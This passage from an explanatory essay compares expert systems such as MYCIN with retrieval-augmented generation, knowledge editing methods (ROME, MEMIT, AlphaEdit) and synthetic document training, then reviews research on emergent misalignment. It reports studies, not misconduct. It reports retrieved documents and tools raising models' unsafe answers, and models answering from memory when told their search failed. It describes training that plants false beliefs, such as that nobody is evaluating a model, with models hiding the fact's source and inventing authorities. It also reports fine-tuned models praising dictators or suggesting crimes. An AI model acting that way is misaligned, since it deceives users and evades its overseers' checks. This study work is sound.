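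Chandradevan and colleagues set their agents a harder test by deleting every passage that contained the answer. The search tool still returned its five best matches, as such tools normally do, so a failed search looked like a successful one. Opus 5.5 abstained in no more than 2 per cent of cases. It answered correctly from memory in about 41 per cent, and in about half it gave an answer that the automatic scoring counted as wrong, though the scoring was strict.

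The researchers then changed the tool to return the message that it had found nothing reliable and that the index might lack the information. Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models declined to answer 84 per cent of the questions on average, up from 24 per cent. For Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the rate rose only from 1.4 to 3.2 per cent. An instruction in the system prompt, which holds the developer's general instructions to the model, worked better on these two but raised the rate only to 17 per cent.

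Answering from memory is often useful in a general assistant, but it is a problem for an organisation that replaced the documents so that answers would come from them alone. Detecting a failed search is also difficult. A simple detector based on search scores caught 16 to 37 per cent of the unanswerable questions. A language model acting as judge caught 61 to 71 per cent, but it also blocked 28 to 36 per cent of the answerable ones.

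### Several copies of one source

MYCIN's formula overcounted reports that shared a source, as in the Chernobyl example. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open language models for a similar error. The models saw two tables that disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth. The people and organisations in the tables were invented, so the models could not already know the facts. Most models preferred a table from a government agency to one from a social media user.

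When the researchers printed the social media user's table twice, all 13 models came to favour it. When they instead printed it once and credited it to two different users, the models still preferred the government. Repetition influenced the models far more than the number of independent sources did, when it should be the other way round. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped only partly. Extra training of one small model removed up to 79 per cent of the effect. The models had to choose between fixed options without reasoning, so the effect may be less common in practice.

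Naphade found the same tendency with real web pages about disputed yes-or-no questions. Rephrased versions of a single document reversed a model's initial answer in 70 to 77 per cent of cases, compared with 63 to 68 per cent for the same number of different documents. The effect weakened when the prompt already contained a document supporting each side.

By contrast, *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) gave models up to five copies of one document and found almost no significant change in how often the models were right. No other document in that test contradicted the repeated one, which suggests that copies matter mainly when sources conflict. Software can remove exact duplicates before the model reads them, but it is much harder to detect that two differently worded articles rely on the same interview.

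### What the documents do to refusals

Harmless documents can make a model more likely to give unsafe answers to requests it was trained to refuse. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave many more unsafe answers with the documents. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3 to 9.2 per cent.

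Harmful documents explain little of this. Only 5 per cent of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer, and Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9 per cent of the time with the harmless sets alone. Models sometimes used harmless information for a harmful purpose, such as using a text about police tracking vehicles to give advice on avoiding the police. They also sometimes added harmful material from their weights, although they were instructed to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training covers direct questions but not summarising sources. Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed, with 0.3 per cent unsafe answers without documents and 0.7 per cent with harmless ones, so the problem is not inherent in retrieval.

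Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated the possible causes in *RAG-Safety-Bench* by putting 346 harmful questions to five small open models under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random documents. Every model gave unsafe answers most often when the documents included the answer. Documents on the same topic without the answer clearly raised the rate in only one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, a weaker effect than An and colleagues' results would suggest. The models behaved most safely with random documents, so the longer prompt was not the cause.

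Some of that safety was only apparent. Without documents, the model Phi-4 declined one question because the request was harmful, but when given pages about gardening, it declined because the pages did not cover the subject. The second kind of refusal lasts only until someone adds a document that covers the subject.

Tools can also make newer models less safe. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) studied models that handle images as well as text, and found that giving Claude Opus 4.6 tools raised its rate of failed refusals from 13.6 to 18.1 per cent. The study tested tools in general rather than document stores. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) studied web retrieval and traced the harmful content to the model rather than the retrieved page. Training can help. *SafeSearch* (2025) rewarded a search agent for both safety and helpfulness, and the agent still refused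 fewer than 15 per cent of a set of prompts designed to expose excessive caution.

### New guidance on doxycycline

Suppose a clinic's document store holds drug labels and older handbooks that warn against tetracyclines for children under 8. An editor adds the CDC's current advice that doxycycline, a tetracycline, is the first choice for suspected Rocky Mountain spotted fever at any age. In MYCIN, the editor would have had to write this exception into its rule against tetracyclines, but with retrieval the editor only adds a page, and the model has to work out the exception every time someone asks.

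A doctor then asks what to give a five-year-old who has a fever and a rash a week after a tick bite. The question mentions neither the disease nor the drug, so the retriever has to make the kind of connection that BRIGHT tests. R2MED, a benchmark of 876 queries described in *ReasonRank* (2025), tests the same difficulty in medicine. An agent can get round it by thinking of the disease first and searching for its name. The retrieved passage must also contain enough to support the advice. If the software split the page between the name of the disease and the words "at any age", neither half is enough on its own.

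The model now has the new page alongside several older warnings, which may all come from one label. It can detect the conflict only if it identifies doxycycline as a tetracycline. It then has to rank the new page above the more numerous older ones because the new page is more recent and concerns this disease. Its weights may contain the old warning, the new advice or both.

The change must also affect only the questions it was meant for. If another doctor asks about tetracycline itself, or about a long course of doxycycline for a mild infection, the older warnings still matter, so the editor cannot just delete those pages. If the new page gives no dose, the model should search again or tell the doctor that the dose is missing, rather than supply one from memory.

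A strong model can probably manage each of these steps. But if it failed at any of them, it would keep giving the old advice or apply the new advice too broadly, and the editor would find nothing wrong with the documents.

### Results on the three tests

RAG does well on the substitution test. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also asked their five small models ordinary questions. The models answered 4 to 10 per cent correctly without documents and 82 to 92 per cent correctly with the relevant passage. Accuracy fell to between 20 and 33 per cent when the researchers mixed in distracting passages and limited the useful ones, so much depends on selecting the right passages. EMYCIN needed new rules in a fixed format, whereas RAG accepts almost any text. A new field may still need a different retriever, and changing the documents does not remove the model's old answers or its refusal habits.

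Retrieval has mixed results on the local change test. Changing a document is easier than changing a rule, and the 2016 and 2018 indexes show that a simple fact can change throughout. However, unedited documents can stop an edit from changing an answer, and a harmless addition can alter what a model refuses. An editor can check for these problems only by asking the system questions, including some that seem unrelated to the edit.

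RAG does best on the reuse test. Lewis and colleagues used one Wikipedia index to answer questions, check claims and write quiz questions, though they retrained the language model and part of the retriever for each task. The best search method also varied by task. BM25 was slightly better than the trained retriever for checking claims (75.1 against 74.5 per cent) but much worse for answering questions (31.8 against 44.0 per cent). Current models can switch between such tasks on instruction, so the same documents can serve many purposes without further training.

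Documents are also written for particular purposes. If a mechanics' manual like the Pontiac one omits the current that the horn draws, a language model could give a designer a typical figure from its weights, and the designer would need to know that the figure did not come from the manual.

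## Knowledge editing: changing a fact in a model's weights

Adding the CDC's advice on doxycycline to a document store leaves the old warning in the model's weights, where it can still influence the answer. Knowledge editing changes the weights to replace the old answer. It aims to do almost exactly what the local change test requires, and researchers have measured how close each editing method comes.

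### A fact as a key and a value

Editing methods usually split a fact into a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is located in" and "Seattle". A model reads text in fragments and keeps a list of numbers for each one, which its layers update in turn. Each layer includes a feed-forward network with two weight matrices. The first turns the list into another list, called the *key*. The second, W, multiplies the key to produce a *value*, which the layer adds to the fragment's list. Later layers use the updated list to predict the next word. W therefore works somewhat like a lookup table, returning a value that makes "Seattle" likely when it is given the key for "Space Needle".

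But thousands of facts share the same numbers in W, so there is no separate row for the Space Needle. Multiplying any of the keys by the whole matrix gives roughly the right value. Any change to W can therefore alter many values at once, whereas an editor could change one of MYCIN's rules without touching the others, even though those rules lacked semantic modularity.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used a method called *causal tracing* to find out which layers matter. The researchers ran a model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with random noise added to the numbers representing the subject, so that it usually no longer gave the right answer. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one internal state from the first run. If the answer came back, that state must have carried information about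 the fact. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the feed-forward output in the middle layers, at the last fragment of the subject's name, recovered up to 6.6 of those points.

### How ROME changes one fact

Meng and colleagues then used this result to build an editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Suppose an editor wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. Researchers often test with false facts like this because the model cannot already have learned them.

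1. *Find the key.* The software runs the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the keys at one middle layer.
2. *Find the new value.* It searches for a value that makes "Paris" the likely answer, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a".
3. *Change the matrix.* It alters W so that the key now produces the new value.

The third step uses a formula:

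W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

- W is the matrix before the edit and W′ the matrix after it.
- k\* is the subject's key.
- v\* is the new value, and Wk\* is the value the matrix gives now.
- C records which directions keys tend to point in, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text, and C⁻¹ is its inverse.
- ᵀ means that a column of numbers is written as a row.

The difference v\* − Wk\* is the correction needed to the output for k\*. The row (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ determines how much of the correction each key receives, and the division scales it so that k\* receives the full correction. The product of a column and a row has rank one, which gives the method its name.

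An invented example with two-number keys shows where side effects come from. If we leave out C for simplicity and the Space Needle's key is (1, 0), any other key receives the correction in proportion to its overlap with that key. The key (0, 1) has no overlap, so its value stays the same. The key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60 per cent of the correction, even if it belongs to a tower in another city. C reduces these side effects by steering the change away from the directions that keys in ordinary text use most, but it cannot rule them out.

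### The usual scores

Papers on editing mostly report three scores.

- *Efficacy* is the share of edits after which the model favours the new answer, in the wording used for the edit.
- *Generalisation* is the same share for rephrased questions.
- *Locality*, also called specificity, is the share of questions about other subjects whose answers survive.

Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts, to measure all three. Its locality questions are about subjects that share the old answer, such as other landmarks in Seattle, because an edit is most likely to change those answers by mistake. After single ROME edits to the model GPT-2 XL, efficacy was 100 per cent, generalisation 96 and locality 75, down from 78 before any edit. Ordinary further training on the new fact also reached 100 per cent efficacy, but locality fell to 40.

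In one example, the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The ROME-edited model then wrote of him collaborating with "a fellow physician", but still gave Robert Millikan, another physicist, the same field as before. After edits with two of the other methods, the model described Millikan as a medical scientist too.

On CounterFact, efficacy means only that the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, so the model might still write something else.

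### Many edits to one model

ROME changes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), ROME forces the new fact to hold exactly, whereas MEMIT minimises the total error over the new facts and a sample of old ones. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT's efficacy was 97 per cent, compared with 21 per cent when ROME made the edits one at a time.

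AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) protects old facts more strictly. It estimates the keys of existing knowledge from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and allows only changes in their *null space*, the directions in which none of those keys has any component. In the small example, suppose (0.6, 0.8) is a protected key. The row (1, 0) would give it 60 per cent of the correction, but the row (1, −0.75) gives it nothing and still gives the Space Needle the full amount. However, the unprotected key (0, 1), which the first row would leave unchanged, now receives −75 per cent of the correction. The closer the new key is to the protected ones, the larger the change has to be, and a method that limits the size of its changes will make a weaker edit instead. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes this trade-off in AlphaEdit. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3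 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, AlphaEdit's efficacy was 99 per cent and MEMIT's was 66. AlphaEdit's locality was 68 per cent, compared with 89 in the unedited model, so it still disturbed many neighbouring facts.

AlphaEdit's guarantee is exact only if the null space is exact. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that real keys use every available direction to some extent, so the true null space is empty. AlphaEdit treats directions that the keys hardly use as if they were unused, so each edit leaks a little into old knowledge, and the leaks add up. Over 2,000 edits, Liu and colleagues often measured more leakage from AlphaEdit than from MEMIT, which makes no such guarantee.

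In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed the original scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. The table shows efficacy, generalisation and locality on CounterFact as percentages.

| Edits so far | Llama 3 8B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 / 11 / 89 | 16 / 18 / 83 |
| 2,000 | 99 / 93 / 69 | 100 / 96 / 76 |
| 5,000 | 49 / 50 / 49 | 48 / 49 / 51 |
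| 10,000 | 69 / 61 / 53 | 98 / 90 / 62 |

At 5,000 edits all the scores are close to 50 per cent. Each score compares two answers, so guessing would produce about the same result, which suggests that the models could hardly tell the old answers from the new. Suresh and Hariharan could not establish whether GPT-J's later recovery was real or an artefact of the test. At this scale, the harm to Llama 3 8B went well beyond neighbouring facts. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. After about 5,000, the model also became much worse at refusing unsafe requests while still answering harmless ones that sound alarming.

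DEC changed about 3,000 of XCON's rules a year, so a model edited at that pace would reach 5,000 edits in its second year. Replacing the knowledge of a whole field would take far more edits, so editing is a poor way to pass the substitution test.

AlphaEdit's success also depends on the model's design. It largely failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, where its efficacy on CounterFact after 2,000 edits was 49 and 45 per cent. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Phi-3's fused weight matrices and an extra rescaling step in Gemma-2 break the method's assumptions. An editing tool written for one model may therefore need rewriting for another, just as MYCIN's engine contained medical assumptions that nobody noticed until someone used it outside medicine.

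*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that successive edits steadily harm neighbouring facts, and that ROME forgets almost three times as many of its own earlier edits as MEMIT. BetaEdit restores a penalty for disturbing old facts and adds the keys of all earlier edits to the protected set. Liu and colleagues report that it still works after 10,000 edits, when existing methods typically have almost no effect and have badly damaged the model. They also prove that protecting earlier edits keeps the total change to the weights smaller, assuming that edits do not conflict, as they might if an editor had to change the same country's head of state twice.

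Other methods from 2026 let the null space change during editing. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) addresses how to merge edits that several groups made separately. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) instead uses a selector to retrieve the knowledge each question requires, which makes editing more like RAG.

### When the model has to write the answer itself

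Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, suspected that the usual tests were too easy. They collected 19,249 questions from ordinary question-answering benchmarks, edited models to correct their wrong answers, and then asked the questions again in the normal way. The six editing methods succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time on average, whereas earlier papers had reported about 96 per cent. ROME succeeded 58.5 per cent of the time and MEMIT 55.2 per cent.

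The new questions were only slightly harder, and most of the drop came from the scoring. Many earlier tests gave the model the correct answer piece by piece as it produced its own, so an early mistake could not lead to later ones. To score "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", for instance, the software would give the model "Wilhelm Conrad" and check whether it predicted "Röntgen" next.

The tests also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hid whatever the model wrote next. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model gave the right name and then kept repeating it. Letting Llama 3 8B stop by itself reduced ROME's success rate from 95 to 48 per cent, even though the question had the same wording as the edit. Putting ordinary instructions before the question helped the model stop and raised the rate to 56 per cent. Earlier tests had also counted matching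 fragments, which gave somewhat higher scores than having a language model judge whole answers.

Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits in a row. Plain further training of one layer kept 40.5 per cent of the new answers, while the other methods succeeded 9.3 per cent of the time on average. But further training also destroyed many of the model's other answers, and in Llama 2 only 7 per cent of answers to unrelated questions survived. GRACE, which stores edits in a separate module, left all the unrelated answers intact but got at most about 2 per cent of the new ones right. A method can therefore score high on locality even when its edits do almost nothing.

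The six methods did not include AlphaEdit, and the models were small ones from 2023 and 2024. But Suresh and Hariharan also saw models edited with AlphaEdit produce incoherent text despite nearly perfect probability scores. They could not rule out a fault in the published code.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

ROME is based on the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J got right. For each fact, they compared the strength of the causal tracing effect at a layer with how well a ROME edit worked at that layer.

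Tracing results and editing success were essentially unrelated. At layer 6, the layer ROME normally edits in GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8. ROME succeeded more than 96 per cent of the time at every layer tested except the last, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact. Meng and colleagues had seen tracing and editing agree, but they had averaged over many facts, which can hide disagreement on individual ones.

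Editing MYCIN's list of sterile sites changes the entry that the rules use. ROME, by contrast, can evidently override a fact by editing a layer that contributes little to recalling it, so a successful edit does not show that the old fact is gone. The old fact may still affect answers that the edit did not change.

### Consequences that do not follow

In MYCIN, changing a fact also changes the conclusions that depend on it, because the engine works them out again in every consultation. Language models learn many related statements separately. Meng and colleagues acknowledged that ROME edits a fact in one direction only. After an edit that places the Space Needle in another city, an editor needs a second edit to change which landmark the model names for Seattle.

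Two sets of tests from 2023 examine how an edit affects other facts. MQuAKE uses questions that need the edited fact as one step, and RippleEdits covers related facts that the edit should or should not change. Both found that models often repeat a new fact without changing their answers about what follows from it.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, found the same thing in a setting where they could calculate the correct consequences of an edit. They generated sentences about a simplified world in which some facts make others likely. For example, someone who studied at a school of architecture was probably an architect. They trained a language model from scratch on these sentences, edited it, and compared its probabilities with those of a Bayesian model, which updates every related probability by the rules of probability theory. The edited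 model's probabilities consistently differed from the Bayesian model's. One likely reason is that an edit makes a certain next word more probable, and ordinary training doesn't teach a model to revise related facts in response.

### Training on documents that state the fact

Another method imitates how the model originally learned its facts. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, a language model writes thousands of varied documents that take the new fact for granted, and researchers train the target model further on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) started from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact was true. From this they generated 40,000 textbook passages, news articles and academic papers for each fact, and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They began each synthetic document with a special tag. Without the tag and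 the web pages, the model brought up the new fact in answers to unrelated questions, which is a failure of locality.

Slocum and colleagues compared this training with AlphaEdit and with persuasive instructions in the prompt, using 24 false facts and Llama 3.3 70B. They measured what they call *belief depth*, how far an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned normally, in three ways:

- *Generality.* Does the model use the fact in tasks that never mention it? If it holds that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, it should write that into the code for a smart oven, and its estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs should reflect it.
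- *Robustness.* Does the fact survive when someone warns the model that it was trained on something false, or when another model argues against it for four turns?
- *Internal representation.* Do the model's internal numbers for the false statement resemble those for true ones? The researchers tested this with *probes*, simple classifiers trained on those numbers.

AlphaEdit did badly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a fact without the rest. When the fact was given through instructions in the prompt, the model applied it well to related tasks but tended to abandon it when challenged. Facts implanted with synthetic documents generally carried over to related tasks and held up when challenged, though the result depended on how plausible the fact was. Giving a reasoning model more time to think made no consistent difference.

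| Kind of false fact | Example | Under challenge | Strict probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly held | Could not detect it |
| Event the training data covers | A golfer, Dustin Johnson, turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Mostly held | Missed three of five |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Detected it |
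| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Detected it |

The model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the error in a text that stated it. The strict probe used a smaller model, and a detectable difference does not prove that the model treats the fact as false, because the probe may have detected the style of the synthetic documents, which contain unusually many words expressing surprise.

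Training on documents does much better on the reuse test than a matrix update, since the model can use the fact in tasks unlike anything in the training text. Slocum and colleagues attribute much of this to the variety of the documents, because training on paraphrases alone generalised less well. But it is hard to change only the intended fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that training a small model this way on a single false fact left its scores on three standard exams about the same, but greatly reduced its ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river. Narrow training can also alter a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects.

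To avoid a separate training run for each fact, Sutradhar and Roger trained one model on documents about thousands of facts, putting each document's fact before it in a special tag. They then put facts the model had never seen into the tag. On simple questions, the share of answers that acted on such a fact without citing the tag rose from 9 per cent in the original model to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. When a user insisted it was wrong, the model still gave way more easily than models trained on a single fact.

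Their purpose was to test how models behave when they take something false to be true, for example that nobody is evaluating them, so the training succeeds when the model hides where the fact came from. In a clinic, hiding the source would be a fault. MYCIN's WHY command displayed the rule behind a question, whereas this training teaches the model to present a fact from its instructions as its own knowledge. In some answers the model even invented authorities to support the fact.

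### Editing the advice on doxycycline

Suppose a hospital wants to edit a model so that it accepts short courses of doxycycline for children under 8. These answers should change:

- whether a five-year-old can take doxycycline for a week, however someone asks;
- which drug to give first to a young child with suspected Rocky Mountain spotted fever;
- which antibiotics a child of that age can take for a short course, which reaches the same fact from the other end;
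- any task that depends on the fact without stating it, such as writing code that checks prescriptions for young children;
- the general claim that young children should avoid every tetracycline.

These should stay the same:

- the advice against the older drug, tetracycline, for young children;
- caution about doxycycline courses longer than the evidence covers;
- the chemistry, including that doxycycline binds calcium less readily than the older drugs;
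- the history, since doxycycline's label did once warn against it for children under 8;
- advice on other drugs, and the model's refusals.

ROME's format does not suit this change. Its key represents the drug's name, averaged over random contexts, so it has no obvious place for the patient's age or the length of the course. In MYCIN, these would be conditions of the rule. If the keys for doxycycline and tetracycline also overlap, part of the correction would carry over to tetracycline, which needs to keep its warning.

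Hase and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that even a simple new fact may not settle which related answers should change. If a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both something else, and philosophers have no agreed way to choose. Similarly, the doxycycline edit does not settle whether other tetracyclines are safe in short courses, or whether a doctor should prescribe doxycycline for a mild infection that another drug would cure. Specialists might well disagree on these questions, and an edit usually consists of a prompt and a new answer, with no source or date to help resolve them.

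The right degree of certainty for the edited model is also unclear. The reservation study found no staining in 58 children, which is good evidence from a small group. A model can show uncertainty in the probability it gives an answer or in its wording, and Hase and colleagues note that an edit may change one without the other. An edit that raises the probability of "yes" to nearly 1 might leave the wording as cautious as before, or remove a caution that the doctor needed.

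Synthetic documents could handle more of this, because they could include guidelines, leaflets for parents and exam questions that state the age, the length of the course and the continuing warning about tetracycline. The new advice is plausible, and plausible facts held up best in Slocum and colleagues' tests. But those facts were false, and earlier work that Hase and colleagues cite found it easier to insert falsehoods than to correct a model's real mistakes. If the CDC later changed the advice, the hospital would have to write new documents, train the model again and recheck both lists, whereas with a document store it could start by replacing one page.

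## How far facts and procedures are separate inside a model

MYCIN's builders decided which parts of the program were medical knowledge and which were the engine. Nobody does this for a language model, which learns facts, methods and conduct from the same text and stores them all in its weights. Training might still separate them. If it did, people could hope to edit a model's facts without changing the rest, and the side effects of knowledge editing would come only from poor editing tools. Researchers have looked for such a division in both the training documents and the weights.

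### Tracing answers to training documents

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked which training documents matter when a model recalls a fact, and which matter when it solves a maths problem. The exact way to measure a document's influence is to remove it from the training data, train the model again and compare the answers. Nobody can do this for millions of documents, so they estimated the result with an *influence function*:

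influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

- θ stands for the model's weights.
- ∇L(x, θ) is how the model's error on document x changes with each weight, which determines the direction in which training on x pushes the weights.
- H⁻¹ is the inverse of a matrix that records how sharply the total error curves in each direction. It converts that push into an estimated shift of the weights.
- ∇f(θ) is how the score of the model's answer changes with each weight.

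A document gets a high score if training on it shifts the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely. To check the method, Ruis and colleagues removed high-scoring documents from a smaller training set and trained the model on what remained. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

They scored 5 million documents for two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the tallest mountain is, and 40 maths problems. In each maths problem, the model had to evaluate an expression like (7 − 4) × 7, find the slope of a line through two points, or solve a simple equation.

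For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55 per cent of the factual questions but only 7 per cent of the maths problems. For the larger model, the figures were 30 per cent and zero. Answers to steps in many of the arithmetic problems occurred elsewhere in the sample, so the smaller model had been trained on them, but they had little influence on its output.

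Documents influenced the maths answers through the method they showed. A document that influenced the answer to one slope problem tended to influence the others too, although the numbers were different. For the larger model, the 100 most influential documents for every slope problem included at least one that gave the method in code or as a formula. Most pairs of factual questions had no such overlap in the documents that influenced them, and their answers depended more on individual documents than the maths answers did.

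The sample of 2.5 billion text fragments was only part of the training data, so it may have missed a rare document containing the exact worked solution. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely because the influential documents they found were plainly relevant. Some of the overlap also came from how documents laid out their steps, and the maths was elementary. The results are still good evidence that models learn facts and procedures from different kinds of document, but they do not show that a model stores the two in different weights.

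### Deleting what a model has memorised

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire directly examined the weights of OLMo-2 7B, a model whose training text is public.

Merullo and colleagues' method relies on *curvature*, which is how sharply a model's error rises when its weights change slightly in a given direction. A passage that the model has memorised word for word depends on directions that hardly any other text uses, so those directions look almost flat when curvature is averaged over a large amount of text, while directions that many kinds of text share stay curved. The researchers estimated this average for each component of a weight matrix from the matrix's inputs and the error signals that training sends back through it. In three of the model's 32 layers, they kept enough of the most curved components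 to make up 60 per cent of the total curvature, and deleted the rest.

The deletion reduced the share of a set of memorised passages that the model continued word for word from 99.9 to 3.4 per cent. For famous quotations, which were not used to tune the method, the share fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The table shows how much of its original accuracy it kept on other tasks.

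| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and maths problems | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The first three rows resemble an expert system whose inference engine still works but whose knowledge base is damaged. Arithmetic does not fit this pattern, because it is a procedure but fell further than fact recall. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and arrived at 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

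Merullo and colleagues offer two possible reasons. A model of this size may have memorised sums much as it memorises facts, or exact calculation may need specialised weights that other tasks seldom use. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but under both, the division depends on how widely the model uses a set of weights. The results for facts fit this pattern. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, while accuracy on a rarer one, the chief executive of a company, fell by 78 per cent.

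The sheep problem may also explain why arithmetic looked like a general skill in the Cohere models. Ruis and colleagues traced whole worked solutions. These consist largely of choosing and writing the steps, which the edited model could still do.

This result counts against the idea that a trained model can be turned into a shell by deleting its facts. The deletion left the most common facts in place and damaged a skill that every field needs. It may also be temporary, since Merullo and colleagues expect that further training could bring back some of the memorised text.

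### When training on one subject changes conduct on others

In NEOMYCIN, people could edit the medical knowledge without changing the diagnostic strategy. A language model has no such separation to protect its conduct, including what it refuses to do and whether it tells users the truth. Retrieved documents can weaken a model's refusals while they are in the prompt, and training on a narrow subject can change its conduct permanently.

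Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, then asked it questions unrelated to code. It sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes. They called this *emergent misalignment*. A misaligned model behaves in harmful ways that its developers did not intend. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the insecure code alone could not have caused it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarises this experiment, which made emergent misalignment widely known.

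The model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), the researchers chose the eight afterwards because the answers were interesting, so 6 per cent is the fairer estimate. Betley and colleagues found in *Weird Generalization* (December 2025) that even training a model on outdated bird names shifted its behaviour broadly.

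The effect does not depend on code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

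### Why the effect spreads

One explanation is that bad advice is evidence about the kind of person who gives it. A model learns from its original training text to imitate many characters, and further training on bad advice moves it towards the characters who would give such advice. These characters also behave badly on other subjects.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found direct evidence for this. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that splits a model's internal numbers into a large set of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They compared the features before and after training on wrong answers and found one, which they called the "toxic persona", that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the retrained models. Misalignment also appeared when they rewarded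 a reasoning model for wrong answers without giving it examples to copy. A reward is a single number, which carries too little information to teach a new character, so the character was probably already there. Some of the resulting models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and searched a million web documents for their origin. They found stories about villains, domination and harmful schemes. Training on those stories did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers made from the same content did. Apparently, a model can be trained on stories about villains without behaving like them, but becomes misaligned when it is trained to answer questions as one.

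The rival explanation is that the breadth is an accident of training. It holds that the changes that teach a model to give bad advice happen to alter weights that also serve other behaviour, with no character involved. Nadaf tested both explanations on the language model Qwen2.5-14B. The model read the same answers twice, first after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and then after an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. The difference in its internal numbers between the two readings pointed in much the same directions in four unrelated subjects, and it existed before any training on bad advice.

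Nadaf then blocked those directions while training the model on bad advice. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, whereas blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to a model without this training made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned. This favours the explanation based on characters, but blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the result does not show that a developer could teach the narrow lesson without the misalignment spreading. The model's free answers also did not reproduce the contrast with the security course. Versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and versions trained on the educational framing did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time.

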